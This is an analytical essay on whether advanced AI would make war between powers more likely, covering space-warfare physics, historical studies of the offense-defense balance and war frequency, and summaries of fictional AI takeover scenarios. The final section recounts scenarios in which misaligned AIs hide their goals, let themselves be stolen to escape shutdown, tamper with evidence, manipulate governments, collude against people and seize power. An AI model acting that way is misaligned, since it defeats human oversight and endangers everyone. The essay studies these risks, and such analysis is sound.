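The attacker also has to work with old information. At launch, its view of the target is 10 years out of date, and a projectile at half the speed of light takes another 20 years to arrive. In those 30 years, a space habitat moving unpredictably at one kilometer per second could end up anywhere within about six Earth-Sun distances of its expected position, whereas a planet can't hide this way. However, projectiles can steer as they approach, so the habitat would also need to avoid detection by their sensors.

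The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that in a war between two equally capable civilizations, each controlling a galaxy, the defender would have a strong advantage. In a 2026 video about Millidge's essay, Wiblin explains that defenders only have to push a projectile slightly off course, not destroy it, because space is so empty that it will probably hit nothing else.

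An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that deflection could take a lot of energy: about 10²⁰ joules for a million-ton projectile, or roughly two months of the world's current energy use. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. The defender's bigger problem is finding every projectile in time, particularly if the attacker sends huge numbers of small ones.

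Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. The critique points out that their beams spread with distance, which makes them much less useful between galaxies than between neighboring stars. A mirror 1,000 kilometers wide could focus near-infrared light onto a spot about 230 kilometers across at a distance of 10 light years. At the distance of the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years, the spot would be nearly 60 million kilometers across. A far larger mirror would reduce the spread, if attackers could build one.

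Conquering territory is harder than destroying it because invaders have to slow down. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket with a starting mass of 31 tons. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that braking would also reveal the invaders, whether they used a rocket or the drag of a magnetic sail.

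The defender could also retaliate. If it saw the launch in year 10 and immediately fired similar projectiles, its own planet would be hit in year 20 and the attacker's in year 30. Weapons hidden far from any planet could retaliate even after a surprise attack. But the defender would need to know who had attacked, and a false alarm would be very dangerous. It would take 20 years to ask the suspected attacker for an explanation and get a reply, and by then the defender's planet might have been destroyed.

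### Whether settlement would lead to war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. The technology for moving asteroids away from Earth could also move them toward it, and distant settlements could become hostile powers that no common government could restrain. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Phil Torres argues that settlers would diverge into many species and cultures, too far apart for any authority to keep the peace. Each would have reason to fear the others and might strike first.

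*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Physics also gives some reason to doubt the picture. Striking first makes sense if it disarms the enemy, which is plausible against one inhabited planet but much less so against millions of moving habitats. Deudney and Torres are therefore more convincing about young settlements than about mature ones.

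JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that with enough independent settlements, someone will eventually cause a disaster that destroys the galaxy. Possible causes include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. One critic replied in the comments that most such disasters either allow a defense or depend on shaky physics. *Space settlement and the time of perils* adds that some settlements could survive a hostile superintelligence by cutting off communication, and that only a minority would have to survive for a large future.

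If defense does win over long distances, the first settlers could keep what they take. Sandberg suggests they could also deter invaders by threatening to destroy their resources rather than surrender them. If they carried out the threat, an invader who wanted the resources would lose whatever it had used in the invasion. But the threat wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to destroy its rival, and Millidge makes exceptions for ideological attackers and for young civilizations that haven't prepared their defenses. The critique adds that assuming equal rivals comes close to assuming the conclusion.

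Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if defense is strong enough, each power could keep its initial share of star systems indefinitely. The decisive conflict would then be over who settles first, and it might happen on Earth or near the Sun, before most settlement probes had left.

### Dividing space in advance

To prevent such a conflict, a treaty would have to divide distant galaxies as well as the solar system. Suppose A and B split only the Sun's output, 60–40. If Sandberg is right, A could then win the race to nearly every other galaxy, leaving B with almost nothing outside the solar system. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If the prize is the reachable universe, B would rather fight before the launch than lose the race. Both would do better under a treaty that gave B between 30 and 50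 than by fighting.

The powers could sign a treaty dividing space by region, by lottery or in fixed shares, like the 50/25/25 split in one fictional scenario. If defense is strong, the treaty would need outside enforcement only until the settlers arrived and built their defenses. Before then, each power would have to check that the others' probes weren't heading for stars outside their share. Building and launching the probes together might make this easier.

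Sandberg stresses that the parties must agree on the rules before they lose contact, because they can't enforce coordination once they are so far apart. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread mining and settlement to keep options open. A delay would give the powers time to agree on shares, but each would need to trust that the others weren't secretly starting early.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined, prohibits countries from claiming territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. It also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

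The Outer Space Treaty doesn't say who owns mined material. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract from asteroids, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States promotes, also permit mining. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that seizing power with a Dyson swarm is currently completely legal. This is probably too strong, since a swarm that took most of the Sun's light might count as claiming territory by use, which the treaty bans. Still, the treaty has no rule for sharing sunlight.

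It is unclear whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction covers a fast projectile or a giant laser. An AI acting independently of any state would not be a party to the treaty. The treaty sets no penalty for violations, and a country can withdraw with one year's notice. At the growth rate in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a Dyson swarm would triple in size during that year.

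## What past wars and weapons suggest

Many arguments about war between AI powers rest on general claims about war, such as that states fight more when attack is easy. Scholars have tested some of these claims against past wars. The results apply mainly to states that control their AI, where people would still decide whether to fight. Even for those states, great-power wars are so rare that a conclusion can depend on one or two cases.

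### Whether states fight more when attack is easy

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. Easy conquest tempts aggressors and makes peaceful states less secure, which gives those states more reason to seize buffer territory, strike first and hide their plans. The table gives Van Evera's ratings for Europe. "Arms" mainly means military technology and doctrine, and "diplomacy" mainly means whether allies or outside powers such as Britain would help a victim.

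| Period | Arms favored | Arms and diplomacy together favored | Leaders thought the overall balance favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1815–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
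| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

The amount of war matches leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense better than it matches the actual balance, but only because of 1890–1918. Machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had given defenders a large advantage, yet all the European powers adopted offensive doctrines and widely expected a quick victory. In the other seven periods, the actual and perceived balance get the same rating, so those periods can't show whether beliefs matter more than reality.

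Van Evera also looks at ancient China, where mass infantry and better siege engines made conquest easier. The number of independent states fell from about 200 in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century. One of the seven then conquered all the others in nine years. Over this period, war became more frequent and much more brutal. Van Evera considers this a weak test because we know too little about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes. He thinks the European test is fairly strong. But the European ratings are one scholar's estimates, made by someone who already knew when the wars happened.

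*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) finds nearly the opposite. It treats long wars of attrition as a sign that defense had the advantage, and short, decisive wars as a sign that attack did. Between 1648 and 1789, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, the median war involving a great power lasted four years. Between 1815 and 1913, it lasted less than ten months. Great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period, or about once every 7 years, but only 4 times in the later one, or about once every 25 years.

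The two findings may be compatible. Three of the four later wars came between 1859 and 1870, in the only part of that century when Van Evera thinks attackers really had the advantage. His theory may help explain when the wars happened, even if it doesn't explain why there were so few. However, his rating for 1856–71 depends on diplomacy, since Britain and Russia stood aside while Prussia and France attacked their neighbors. Fearon objects that counting diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance comes close to saying that states fight less when they try to avoid war.

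Fearon suggests that strong offense can make leaders cautious, because they are more likely to lose everything. Suppose the value of territory to a state rises with the square root of the amount it holds. If a war would give it all of a region or none, with equal chances, it should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 25%. If total victory, total defeat and a stalemate that leaves it with half are equally likely, the threshold rises to 32%. Two such states would both prefer peace to war if each got 25–75% of the region when stalemate is impossible, but only 32–68% when it is possible, so peace is easier to arrange when wars are decisive. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who treated strong offense as a reason for caution. The argument also wouldn't apply to an AI that was indifferent to risk.

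Some of Fearon's other evidence supports the usual theory. Great powers have avoided major wars with each other since nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. Neighbors have more to quarrel about, but distance also protects defenders. Distance would give little protection against an AI attacking over computer networks.

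Statistical tests have mostly gone against offense-defense theory. *Offense-Defense Theory* (Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, 2005) used models of wars and militarized disputes across the international system, and its results cast doubt on whether shifts in the offense-defense balance matter much. *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* (Nilsson, 2012) found that wars between 1817 and 1992 did not fit the theory's expectations, and concluded that strong offense should cause less arms racing and fear than the theory's supporters assume.

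These tests depend on measuring the balance accurately, and many critics doubt that anyone can. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reviews the arguments of one such critic, Keir Lieber. Lieber argues that defenders also need mobility, to bring up reinforcements, and attackers also need firepower, to break through, although scholars often assume that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. He also argues that Prussia in 1864–71 and Germany in 1914 and 1939 attacked to gain power relative to their rivals, and chose weapons and plans to suit that goal.

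Blagden's middle position seems sensible. The balance between attack and defense affects whether a state that already has a reason to fight thinks it can succeed, but it doesn't create the reason. If this is right, AI weapons that favored attack would be most dangerous between rivals that already had a serious dispute, such as the United States and China over Taiwan.

### Whether new technology changes the balance

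In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defense, because earlier technologies apparently didn't. The share of the world's population killed in war varied a great deal from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The cost of computing has also fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet, and the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that because attackers also have to defend themselves, a technology that favors attack may not help either side much overall.

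War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense, though. A forum reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that strong defense can also cause enormous losses by making wars longer, as in the First World War. The death rate also combines how often wars happen with how deadly they are. If nuclear weapons made great-power wars a tenth as common and ten times as deadly, the long-run average death rate would be the same, but we could learn little about the danger from several peaceful decades.

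The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have controlled in prehistory. The reply also argues that a temporary advantage is enough for conquest, because a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later faces the same weapons. This matters especially for AI, since a leader might have an advantage for only a few months.

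The worst wars have also become deadlier, according to the reply. No conflict before 1600 in Tabarrok's data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several did in each century afterward. One commenter explained this differently, saying that wars used to be local and happened at different times. Suppose ten equally populous regions each lose 5% of their people in a war. The world loses 0.5% of its people per decade if the wars happen in ten different decades, but 5% if they all happen in the same one, even though no region's war is any worse. A war between AI powers with computers and allies around the world would probably hit many regions at once.

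Other commenters objected that castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks had all clearly changed how easy it was to attack. The most important objection is that past deaths don't reflect the danger of weapons that states could have built but never used, such as nuclear bombs designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible. Tabarrok's evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will favor attack, but a weak reason to rule out a disaster. Attempts to forecast changes in the balance between attack and defense have often failed, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website.

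### How often great powers fight

Wars between great powers have become rarer but bloodier since 1495, according to the political scientist Jack Levy's data. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined, and that the "long peace" since 1945 is part of this trend. If Pinker is right, the forces that restrain governments today might also restrain governments with advanced AI.

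But a few peaceful decades may be luck. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new one began every 1.9 years on average. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused more than 16 million. A quarter of the wars were large, which Clauset defined as having at least 26,625 battle deaths.

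| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–39 (also counted above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of large wars never changed. About 62% of them included a period at least as long and peaceful as 1940–2003. The postwar peace would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century, or 5–6% per decade.

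This doesn't prove that the risk is constant, because a test that needs another hundred years of data to detect a large improvement could easily miss a real one. Clauset concludes that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found no clear decline in war of the kind Pinker describes, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods. They found that the gaps between conflicts are so long that a few decades of peace are not statistically significant. They also found that war deaths may have no finite average, so one future war could kill more people than all earlier wars combined. World population limits the toll in practice, but that limit is very high. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) found no general decline in war's deadliness either, though it did find that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War.

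Other methods do find changes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found shifts in the statistical pattern around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The world wars fall between the shifts around 1910 and 1950. If these shifts are real, the risk of war can rise suddenly as well as fall, and advanced AI might cause another shift.

Researchers disagree about whether war has declined partly because they count different things. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the size of wars, but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle has fallen since 1947. Clauset prefers absolute numbers, because dividing by a growing population nearly always produces a decline. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries has the same problem. UN membership has grown so much since 1945 that there are more than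 14 times as many pairs, so the rate could fall even if the number of wars rose sharply. Absolute numbers seem more relevant to the danger from AI powers, since a few governments could start a war that affected everyone.

History offers even less evidence about whether the number of great powers affects how often wars happen. Fearon describes a study by Ted Hopf that compared Europe in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. The number of leading powers changed between these periods, but wars were about equally frequent in both.

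#### How wars become large

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, asked whether the worst wars start intensely, last a long time or escalate. Using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, they found that escalation was essential. A war's length explained only about 15% of the variation in its size, and models without escalation produced too few very large wars. In civil wars, battle deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall to a tenth.

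Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. Wars between states killed about 93,000 people in battle on average, compared with 21,000 for civil wars, even though civil wars lasted longer. The evidence on yearly changes in wars between states is thin, because it comes from only 18 wars, but it suggests that shorter wars aren't necessarily less deadly and that nobody can judge a war's eventual size from how it begins.

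### Rising rivals and preventive attacks

The fear that a rival is about to pull ahead has often preceded war. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Van Evera argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary provoked the crisis of July 1914, which led to the First World War, partly because they expected their position to get worse.

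Allison's rate of 12 wars in 16 cases is probably too high an estimate for AI powers. Critics have questioned his choice of cases, and rivals that fought are easier to notice than rivals that quietly adjusted. Both cases since 1945, including the Cold War, ended peacefully, and none of the 12 wars was between two nuclear powers. But none of the 16 rising powers threatened to become unbeatable within a year or two, as a state with superintelligence might.

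The closest precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. The United States had a weapon that could have devastated the Soviet Union and knew the Soviet Union was trying to build its own, but it did not attack. American officials discussed preventive war between 1949 and 1954, but seldom seriously, according to Van Evera. This is some evidence against the RAND finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. But the American arsenal was small at first, and a war would have meant fighting the Soviet army in Europe. A state with a monopoly on AGI might expect a much easier victory.

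States have attacked nuclear programs several times. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, but these attacks seemed too dangerous. North Korea could have bombarded Seoul, and by 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons.

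The pattern suggests that fear of retaliation discourages governments from preventive attacks even when they take the threat seriously. This is reassuring about the United States and China, which could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, but less so about an AI project in a weaker country. The effects of successful strikes are also uncertain. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear program.

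In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in two Gulf states. This is a more direct precedent for attacks on AI infrastructure, and it shows that hosting another country's data centers can be dangerous. But the conflict had already begun, and the targets were commercial cloud facilities, so the attack is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's research.

### Smaller wars as a route to great-power war

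Great powers may also enter a war that began between weaker parties. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. It models the danger by multiplying four quantities:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × share in which de-escalation fails

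The paper calls the result a conditional probability, but its formula includes a yearly rate, so it gives the expected number of great-power wars per year. The paper also gives no numbers for most of the quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 61 smaller wars a year, 10% draw in rival great powers, a fifth of those create serious pressure to escalate, and de-escalation works 99% of the time. The expected number is then 0.012 a year, or about one great-power war every 80 years. If AI reduced the success of de-escalation from 99% to 97%, the expected number would triple.

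De-escalation seems to have worked very well during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, none of which led to direct war between them. The paper argues that the risk was high and that the superpowers managed it successfully. In 1973, the Yom Kippur War led the United States to raise its military alert level. Between 1977 and 1984, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or almost three a week. Leaders usually had hours to decide what to do, and they could restrain their allies or distance themselves from them. Autonomous weapons and faked videos might give leaders less time and make it harder to tell what had happened.

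The record of no escalations is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of 40 proxy wars had an independent 7% chance of leading to superpower war, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. The count also excludes Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other directly. Levy's data include Korea as a great-power war, so the true rate of escalation is above zero.

A second model in the paper covers indirect effects by multiplying the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share that lead to war, by a factor for the instability that smaller wars cause. A factor of 1 would mean no effect. According to the paper, the factor will probably rise because smaller wars can upset alliances, spread disinformation and speed up arms races. But the paper doesn't estimate the size of the rise or the risk of great-power war from other causes, so its suggestion that smaller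 wars might be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict in importance is still a hypothesis.

#### What Ukraine shows about AI weapons

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of how AI performs in a large war. According to the same paper, Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Some Russian Lancet drones carry Nvidia chips that help them recognize targets near the end of their flight. Neither side has used fully autonomous swarms. The war has shortened the development of new weapons from years to months.

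In the war in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance seem so far to have helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders can use them to inflict extremely heavy losses on large armored assaults, which fits the expectation that better targeting would favor defense on land. But both sides have similar drones, so the war is weak evidence about a conflict in which one side is far ahead. Weapons with more autonomy could also change the balance again.

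The war also suggests that a lead in military AI may be hard to keep. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Russia, Iran and North Korea share designs, workers and battlefield lessons. Smaller groups are adopting drones too. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, though they seem to have learned from other people rather than from AI. Drones are much easier to copy than the most advanced AI models, which need huge data centers to train. A leader could therefore quickly lose its lead in drones but keep its lead in the AI that designs and directs them.

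## Written scenarios of war among AI powers

No past war had an autonomous AI on either side, so some researchers write detailed fictional scenarios of such a war. Several of these scenarios come close to a world war but end in a deal between the rival AIs.

### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario forces the writer to decide who does what, when and why, which can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) applies this test to policy, and says most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world where they succeed.

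Scenarios can also draw attention to mechanisms people have overlooked. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, people discover that an AI called Agent-4 has dangerous goals and shut it down without a struggle. Kokotajlo now considers this a flaw, because an AI that capable would probably resist. A newer scenario from the same group explores how such an AI might resist. Kokotajlo says he hadn't carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in those circumstances before reading it.

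A scenario can't show how likely its events are. Each added detail lowers a story's probability or leaves it unchanged. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. With twenty steps, the chance is about 1%.

Detail tends to make a story feel more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations.

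Any one plot is improbable, but war could still be likely because it could start in many ways. A hundred mutually exclusive paths to war with a 0.2% chance each would add up to 20%. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy but describes its story as only one of many possible futures.

### The contest between Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. The fictional company OpenBrain, which dominates the American race in the earlier story, now leads two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month. Its best model, Agent-4, now fights back.

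The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI's ability to manipulate people plays a larger role. It is still set in 2027 so that fewer things change at once, although 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast for superhuman AI. They think similar events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on the speed of takeoff than on its date.

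#### The pact

The Chinese company DeepCent starts more than six months behind OpenBrain, but steals one of its earlier models and turns it into Deep-1. By September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is far better than people at AI research and hacking, and has hidden goals of its own. It expects OpenBrain to find out and shut it down or retrain it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

Deep-1 already runs most of DeepCent's research, and it is misaligned too. Agent-4 and Deep-1 would each like to cooperate while this is useful and then seize power alone. To prevent either from doing so, they form a single organization from hundreds of thousands of copies of both models, in which each depends on the other. Agent-4's ideas make Deep-1 much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Unlike in the merger Dai proposed, each AI keeps its own goal, and the pact is safe only while neither can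 win alone.

In October, a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain researchers' evidence against Agent-4. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the White House has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, and human experts can't be sure which AI to trust. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway. China freezes its own copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but the AI has already hidden others elsewhere.

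#### The host countries

Agent-4 now needs computers and allies. It makes itself available for anyone to download and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they will soon be powerless without its help.

The United States threatens to punish any country that hosts Agent-4, but offers to share 15% of its AI computing power, along with access to Elara-3. Governments that accept must let American inspectors look for Agent-4 in their large data centers. The closest US allies also get votes on some major decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4.

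Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, so that governments need its help to fight them. As tensions rise, many host countries let it control the targeting of drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks military software in the others. Deep-2 gains similar influence over China's forces. But neither AI can break into nuclear command systems. Together they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They also expect to fall behind, because the United States has far more computing power to improve Elara-3, and this gives them the usual motive for preventive war.

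On December 4, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Iran threatens more attacks unless the United States stops developing AI, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response. (The scenario dates from around the start of 2026, shortly before Iran's real attack on Amazon facilities there.)

American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises against it because Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't fear retaliation as people do. The two AIs expect to become irrelevant if they wait, and think the chance of controlling galaxies is worth the risk of destruction. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a large enough war, so they contact Elara-3 directly.

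#### The 50/25/25 split

Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and offer to leave it alone in return for most of space. In the final deal, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government.

These are very good terms for two AIs that would probably lose a war. In the scenario, Elara-3 agrees to them because it is averse to risk and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Risk aversion alone might not be enough to explain the deal. Take the earlier example of a power that values every tenfold increase in resources equally, where the winner of a war gets 1,000 units and the loser gets 1. That power would accept 250 units instead of fighting only if its chance of winning was below about 80%. If Elara-3's chance was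 higher, it must have been more cautious than this power or have put great weight on the deaths.

#### Consensus-1

Elara-3 may soon be powerful enough to break the deal, so the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Its public job is to enforce an AI arms control treaty among the United States, China and the few other countries with enough computing power to threaten it. It also secretly enforces the division of space, which only the AIs and the top of the US government know about.

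Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. They also have to find hidden data centers and watch for biological weapons. The treaty could collapse at any point during these months, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to attempt a takeover if it does.

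The treaty holds, and by the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and limits the speed of AI progress. Over the following decades, the AIs help bring down China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States. People settle other star systems but have permanently lost three-quarters of space.

#### The writers' doubts

The scenario's main writer finds it equally plausible that the deal would collapse, leading to an attempted AI takeover and a world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. If other writers do the same, scenarios will end in deals more often than real crises would.

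Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's role-played exercises. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have started. The main writer is also more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the team. This matters a great deal to the ending, because if Elara-3 had also been misaligned, no party to the negotiations would have been bargaining on behalf of humans.

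The writer tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. This might mean that rivals who can't trust each other need an enforcer like Consensus-1. But the writer took the idea from *AI 2027* and admits that a lack of imagination could also explain the similarity.

The plot also depends on some convenient technology. American inspectors can recognize Agent-4 by a digital "fingerprint" that it can't disguise, an assumption the writers consider highly uncertain. The methods for checking compliance with the treaty work only because people invested in them beforehand.

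The story's treatment of public opinion is another weak point. Early on, a faulty AI software update kills four hospital patients, and the outrage helps push the government to act. One reader replied that people would soon forget such an incident, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to cause a comparable shift.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* also has a version of Consensus-1 in each of its endings, which diverge when OpenBrain's oversight committee decides what to do about Agent-4.

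In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing AI at full speed, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. China's best AI, DeepCent-2, recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. The two AIs agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments let AI run a huge arms buildup. By the end of 2028, new factories produce a million robots a month.

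In 2029, the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. The arms race never leads to war between the countries, but fear of war leads them to give the AIs control of their militaries.

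In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, but the US government has the company's domestic competitors sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. China, which was already preparing to invade Taiwan, considers war but does nothing. The two governments fail to reach a deal at this point because neither wants to seem weak or trusts the other to comply. The scenario gives much less explanation of why China doesn't attack.

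In July 2028, DeepCent-2 betrays China and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 and the United States get most of space because they are stronger. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 is also on the stronger side but gets only a quarter of space, perhaps because its rivals control weapons in many countries and are ready to use them. Consensus-1 again enforces both a public treaty and a secret one. Once it runs on most chips in China and the United States, either government would have to win a civil war against its own AI before it could attack the other. In 2030, the AIs organize a bloodless coup in China.

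### Scenarios that end in war

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is a strategic argument rather than a story. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI and that AI automates most AI research. Superpowers then race for an overwhelming advantage. If such an advantage is possible, the race has three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, people lose control of AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks and starts a major war. An attack is likely if AI progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide its progress, because the trailing side can then see that this is its last chance to attack.

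The list looks complete partly because its assumptions rule out effective international agreements, which excludes endings like the treaties that Consensus-1 enforces. Sabotage might also delay the leader enough to keep the race going without a major war.

Middle powers are too weak to win the race or stop it, and they have little control over which outcome they get. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, but AI Scenarios predicts that superpowers would replace these supplies within a few years. Some middle powers could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to define what would trigger an attack, and they couldn't carry out the threat in small steps.

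A middle power might therefore make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nobody could make it do so. If each of these four conditions had a 60% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the wager would have only a 13% chance of success. Such odds make it more plausible that some governments would gamble on Agent-4 instead.

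#### RAND's eight futures

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sketch eight futures and test their ideas in 26 interviews. They chose the futures for their impact, even if unlikely. In these futures, either several actors race closely or one is clearly ahead.

If the race to build AGI is close, democracies might keep a joint lead, or the United States and China might enter a new cold war. AGI might also spread so widely that criminals and companies weaken every state, or an accident might lead to a treaty that both superpowers secretly violate. If one actor leads, it might be the United States or China. That lead might also provoke a war, or AGI systems might work together to take power from people.

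In the war scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", America's lead in AI and its restrictions on chip exports convince China that it is about to fall behind permanently. Like Japan before Pearl Harbor, China decides to act while it can, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan. The scenario ends before any fighting. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might hold it back.

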